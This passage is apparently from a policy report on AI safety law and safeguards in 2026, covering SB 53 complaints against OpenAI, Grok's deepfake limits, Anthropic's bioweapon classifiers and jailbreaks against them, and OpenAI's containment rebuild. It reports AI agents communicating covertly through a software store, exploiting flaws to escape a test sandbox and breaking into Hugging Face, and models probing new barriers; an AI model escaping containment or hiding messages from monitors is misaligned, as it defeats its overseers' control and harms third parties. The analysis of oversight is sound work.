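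The legal framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company estimates risks by tier "where appropriate and practicable", "may" consult outside experts, and does not tie a particular safeguard to each tier. It promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it decides what level is acceptable.

The legal framework is firmer on one point, though. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The legal framework contains no such exception. OpenAI could add one, but it would have to publish the change and explain it.

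### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, before OpenAI had a separate legal framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first model rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at this rating against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

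OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

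Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on approximate ones.

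OpenAI may have intended this reading all along. But a company that writes a rule, interprets it and measures whether it applies can decide in its own favour at each step. A court could overrule OpenAI, but only if the Attorney General sued, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Purely voluntary rules have the same weakness. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for programmers. A later xAI model lied 49 per cent of the time, just under the limit.

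After the dispute, OpenAI published its legal framework and presented it as the document SB 53 requires. This left the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating, as a voluntary policy. OpenAI may have wanted one document that fitted both California and EU law, but the change also made it harder to bring the same complaint again.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project filed a second complaint, this time based on the new framework. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the models' system cards mentioned the legal framework's tiers. The cards rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations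 of SB 53.

OpenAI said that it was "confident" it had complied and that it shares its findings through system cards and frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the legal framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

The omission makes little practical difference for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical and readers can compare the definitions to see that this corresponds to tier 3. The same is true of biology. The omission is more serious for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no overall rating that readers could use to work out the tier. OpenAI had written in May that it currently estimated the severity and probability of this risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments they make under their frameworks, including the results.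 If OpenAI assessed the risk, it should have published a summary, and if it did not assess the risk, it may have broken its own framework.

OpenAI has possible defences. The act requires a summary but does not explicitly require it to name a tier. The words "where appropriate and practicable" may also allow the company to omit the exploratory tiers. OpenAI may have assigned tiers in its confidential report to the EU. The complaint is even weaker for manipulation, which is not a catastrophic risk under California law, although SB 53 still allows penalties for a company that ignores its own framework.

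The complaint is some evidence of paper compliance, because a company that used the tiers to decide on releases would probably mention them when explaining those decisions. OpenAI may be making its real decisions under the Preparedness Framework, while its legal framework plays a role similar to that of the compliance offices Lauren Edelman described.

But the missing tiers do not prove that the models were less safe. OpenAI still acted on its voluntary framework, pausing some internal work on Astra after the Critical rating until it had stronger security controls. The missing tiers also do not prove that legal force made the document weak. OpenAI could have complied with SB 53 by using the Preparedness Framework, which has more specific safeguards, if it covered the required subjects. OpenAI chose to write a second document, and SB 53 set too few minimum standards to prevent it from being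 vaguer than the first.

The penalty gives OpenAI little reason to settle the question. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. Gallagher valued the company at $730 billion in the spring of 2026.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California acted after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued on 16 November.

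The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself: the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which allows the state to act against conditions that endanger the community. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case, but the court could also decide the case without ruling on SB 53.

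The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides for a fine. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. The older laws also fit the events better. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and OpenAI's legal framework applies mainly to models it has deployed outside the company, covering internal ones only "in some cases".

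Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that they had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

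One complaint shows how little SB 53's incident reporting can reveal. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. Most of the cases probably fell outside these definitions. Bonta needed subpoenas to ask about them, and he says OpenAI provided little beyond public information and redacted messages.

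Shortly before the bill passed, legislators narrowed several categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. This spares companies from reporting every failed experiment, but regulators may not hear about near misses, which often reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

### Europe's new powers

The EU could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Anthropic's sales were running at nearly $20 billion a year in the spring, so a 3 per cent fine would have been nearly $600 million, hundreds of times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

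By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission may lack authority over such tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers them, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the EU has the same gap as California, because both regulate models mainly when companies release them, and these accidents happened before release.

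### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to close that gap. It proposed that SB 53 require companies to monitor new models during training and testing, watch for serious incidents such as break-ins to computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

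Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI has already paid for much of this monitoring, while a new company would have to hire staff and buy technology before it could compete. OpenAI made much the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, warning the governor that large firms could absorb the costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

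The objection depends on whom the new duties would cover. SB 53's strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If the new duties kept that limit, they would exempt small start-ups and fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals face similar costs and delays, though a rule that binds every competitor is also the usual remedy for free riding.

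In June 2026, Anthropic made a broader proposal under which frontier developers would have to test for a set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results (Anthropic (2026)). Both companies have asked for duties beyond those in SB 53, though each would have a say in how legislators define them.

### What one year of evidence can show

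After a year, we can see how companies interpret the new laws, but not whether the laws prevent catastrophes. If a catastrophe had a 2 per cent chance of happening in a given year and SB 53 halved that risk, the chance of a year without one would rise only from 98 to 99 per cent. A first year without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the act works.

Researchers can measure narrower outcomes sooner, such as whether companies publish model cards on time and follow their own safety frameworks. It will still be hard to separate the effect of SB 53 from the effects of EU law, public pressure and faster AI progress. Few large developers fall outside both laws and could serve as a comparison group, because most companies that train the most powerful models want to sell them in both California and the EU.

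Early results can also mislead. Much of the improvement under Europe's cookie rules came years later, and compliance with SB 53 could also improve over time, particularly if Bonta or a successor brings a case under it. The complaints against OpenAI concern one company's documents, so they cannot show how the law affects the industry.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders may struggle to link an incident to a particular safeguard. The summaries of risks from internal use that large developers normally send the state every three months will stay confidential.

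California's act may not last long enough for a proper study. A December 2025 presidential order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would override them, but did not propose requiring companies to publish safety frameworks.

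## Safeguards on deployed AI models: image limits, bioweapon classifiers and containment

The complaints under California's law have mostly concerned documents, and a document can be vague without making a model more dangerous. Safeguards that companies build into or around their models affect harm more directly. Companies introduced three recent ones for different reasons. xAI limited image editing by its chatbot Grok under pressure from regulators. Anthropic built filters against biological weapons because of its own risk assessment. OpenAI rebuilt its test environments after its models broke into another company's systems.

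### How Grok's image limits came about

People can use Grok inside the social network X or through a separate app and website. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit any picture on X, including other people's photos. Users soon made sexualised images of real people, mostly women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

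xAI already had some safeguards. Its terms banned pornographic depictions of real people, and filters checked requests for certain words. But its own privacy assessment had rated the periodic creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports under that act mentioned Grok as a risk, so the mandated paperwork had not helped either.

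X and xAI began looking into the images on 28 December. RTTNews reported that Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain its actions. On 8 January xAI blocked Grok's public account on X from making sexualised images of identifiable people, and limited all image generation through that account to paying subscribers. The separate app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January xAI extended the ban on sexualised images to the rest of Grok.

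The first block came 11 days after the companies noticed the problem but only three days after Ofcom made contact. That suggests regulators made a difference, although newspapers and politicians were attacking the company at the same time. Britain's Online Safety Act already required X to protect people from intimate image abuse, but it did not specify how, and xAI designed the measures itself, so the limits were not quite a mandated safeguard.

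### Did the image limits work?

The image limits seem to have helped on X itself. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and found people in minimal clothing in over half of them. By 13 and 14 January the share was close to 10 per cent. Some users may have stopped because of the scandal, so the limits may not account for the whole fall.

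The results were much worse away from the public account. Euronews (2026) reported another AI Forensics analysis from mid-January, in which an overwhelming majority of the content people made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. The two results probably differ because they cover different parts of the service.

Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the counts:

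| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The drop between the two rounds is small enough to be due to chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test cannot show how Grok handled the worst requests. The first round also began on the day X announced the wider ban. But X had promised to stop Grok editing real people into revealing clothing, and two weeks later Grok was still doing so in most of the tests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time.

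xAI had fixed the public account first. That was where the images spread fastest and did the most damage, so the order was defensible. It was also where regulators and journalists could most easily see them.

In March 2026, X told Canada's privacy commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner was not persuaded, because X did not disclose the number it had halved and xAI gave no figures for its separate app. In findings published on 11 June, the commissioner concluded that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law and had taken too long to respond. By then xAI had improved its detection of requests to alter clothing and stopped non-paying users of the separate app from making images in its main image tool. The commissioner accepted that these measures reduced the risk but found that the companies had not shown how well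 they worked.

The commissioner also recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show it was safe. They refused but promised quarterly reports and independent audits. Canadian law gives the commissioner no power to issue orders, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) explains. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found explicit images of prominent women still on xAI's platform. xAI removed the images WIRED had found.

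Ofcom has stronger powers, including fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, but has been slow to use them. According to Digital Policy Alert, it decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X under investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content on 14 October, after X fixed a fault that had let accounts without an age check see pornography. Ofcom had still not issued a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December.

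Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's owner, SpaceX, on 23 November. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon argues that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI (2026), *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). X replied with a long public statement about protecting children. Its tone was much more serious than before, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect in the first week of December, nearly a year after the images spread. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

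### Anthropic's filters against biological weapons

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which volunteers drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for such help in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it activated the policy's stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. No law required the safeguards, though the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect less than three months later.

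The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI models trained to label text as allowed or forbidden. Anthropic starts by writing rules that separate harmless subjects from dangerous ones. In its example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model then writes thousands of sample requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, in several languages and in the styles people use to trick chatbots. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these samples. When a new danger appears, it can change the rules, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers.

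The original system had two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a set threshold. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, updates its estimate with every few characters, and can cut the answer off in the middle. An attacker therefore has to get past both. If each classifier missed 20 per cent of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 per cent would get through:

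0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

The real share would be higher, because a disguise that fools one classifier is more likely to fool the other.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose one request in a million comes from someone trying to make a weapon, and the system blocks 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. It would then block about 500 harmless requests for each attacker it stopped, many of them probably from biology students and researchers. A lower threshold would catch more attackers but also block more scientists.

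### How well the classifiers have held up

Anthropic published the first results for its classifiers in January 2025, four months before it put them into general use. The researchers tested 10,000 computer-written attacks on an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be chance. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7 per cent more computing power.

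Automated attacks are less inventive than human ones, so Anthropic also invited the public to try to break the safeguard. For a week in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. The safeguard was strong but could be beaten, and Anthropic learned where it was weak before anyone could use the flaw to do harm.

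One general weakness was that each classifier checked only half of the conversation, and a request and an answer can each look harmless alone but be dangerous together. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that assesses them together. To save money, it first runs a small check on the main model's internal activity and sends only suspicious conversations to a more powerful classifier. The extra computing cost fell to about 1 per cent, and wrongful refusals fell to about 0.05 per cent of traffic. Testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attacks.

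In February 2026, outside researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute did better, reporting an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The method triggers a very large number of blocked requests, so a company that monitors accounts for them has a good chance of stopping it early. The institute had previously reported that it could break the safeguards of every system it tested, but that doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. It did not name the developers.

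All these figures come from test attacks. Nobody knows how many people have seriously tried to get Claude's help with a biological weapon, or whether anyone the filters stopped could have built one. The filters also protect only Anthropic's service. Anyone who downloads another developer's model can run it without a filter, so the total effect depends on how widely the industry adopts filters, however good each classifier is.

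Anthropic has so far kept the classifiers on its later large models, and was still investing in them in October 2026, eight months after it dropped its promise to pause. They may have outlasted that promise because each new version cost less and irritated fewer customers, whereas a pause would cost more as competition intensified. California's SB 53 may now be part of the reason the company keeps them.

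### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit security flaws, and runs these tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models away from real systems. In July 2026, models escaped the sandbox during one of these tests and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reports that OpenAI shelved the unreleased model involved.

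According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the problem began in May. The sandbox included Artifactory, a program that stores and supplies software components. AI agents first used it to pass messages to each other, which OpenAI had not expected. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then found another, previously unknown flaw in the same program and used it to leave the sandbox.

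The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI noticed models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI had a sandbox and at least some monitoring before the incident, both voluntary, but neither was enough without someone to act on the warnings. This was largely a failure of fidelity, in the sense used earlier.

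### What OpenAI changed, and when

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then restored the work piece by piece under tighter controls.

Official inquiries began in August. Fifteen state attorneys general asked for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report appeared, according to CyberScoop. California opened a formal investigation the same month.

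| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced | Official action around that time |
|---|---|---|
| July | Halted risky research runs | The inquiries below had not begun |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation and wider monitoring | States' letter, Alabama subpoena, California investigation |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | California subpoena |
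| 23 October | Described offline training environments | European Commission had asked about containment |
| 18 November | Described a system for halting models within 35 seconds | California had sued two days earlier |

The August measures are hard to classify as either voluntary or built for regulators. OpenAI had been working on them for weeks, so it probably started before the attorneys general wrote, but several governments were already asking questions when it announced them. It had another reason to slow down, having concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks.

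The August safeguards did not prevent another escape. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training and evaluation for about 11 days (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). Both the July halt and the September pause followed OpenAI's own failures more closely than they followed any government action. The investigations may still have made the company more cautious about resuming.

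OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, in what *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses than for a model in training to use them, but they also show how difficult containment is.

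In the monitoring described in August, lightweight detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine what the model did. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could thus have up to an hour before a person intervened, which is enough time to do a lot of damage.

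In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop may matter more, because the staff who saw the warnings in May and June had a way to end the test but did not decide to do so.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company has also proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they cannot yet be relied on to stop unsafe training runs.

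Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the risk has fallen. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT service's instructions and software, but that finding concerns the product's normal setup, not the new containment. OpenAI also reported that an automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the July incident. This is encouraging, though a system that catches a known attack afterwards may miss a new one.

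### Speed, effect and persistence

| | Grok's image limits | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main origin | Pressure from regulators | Internal assessment | Incident |
| First action | 11 days after the companies noticed the misuse | In place when the model was released | Immediately after the intrusion, but weeks after the first warnings |
| Best published evidence of effect | Revealing images fell from over half to about 10% of samples, but most requests in Reuters' tests succeeded | Successful attacks in a test fell from 86% to 4.4% | No before-and-after figure |
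| Position in late 2026 | Extended, with investigations and lawsuits open | In use for 18 months and much cheaper | Tightened after a second escape |

Anthropic's safeguard, the only one that came from a company's own assessment, looks best on all three measures. The harms, the firms and their budgets differ too much to attribute that result to internal assessment alone.

The measured success rates of these safeguards are not comparable because the tasks are so different. Grok's filters have to handle requests from a huge number of casual users, the line between acceptable and abusive pictures is blurred, and a reporter with a photograph can test the filters in a minute. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject that few people ask about with bad intent, and a failure might stay hidden for years. OpenAI has to contain software that is skilled at finding security flaws.

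The companies also put very different amounts of effort into safety. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. Anthropic had spent months attacking its own classifiers before it relied on them, and OpenAI was willing to delay its largest training run. Regulators also tend to step in where a company is already doing badly, so the selection effect applies here too.

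Image tools offer a closer comparison because the harm is the same. Until January 2026, xAI, like its rivals, largely chose its own filters against sexualised images. xAI's filters let through millions of such images, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused reporters' requests for them in January, even though xAI's Grok was the one under investigation.
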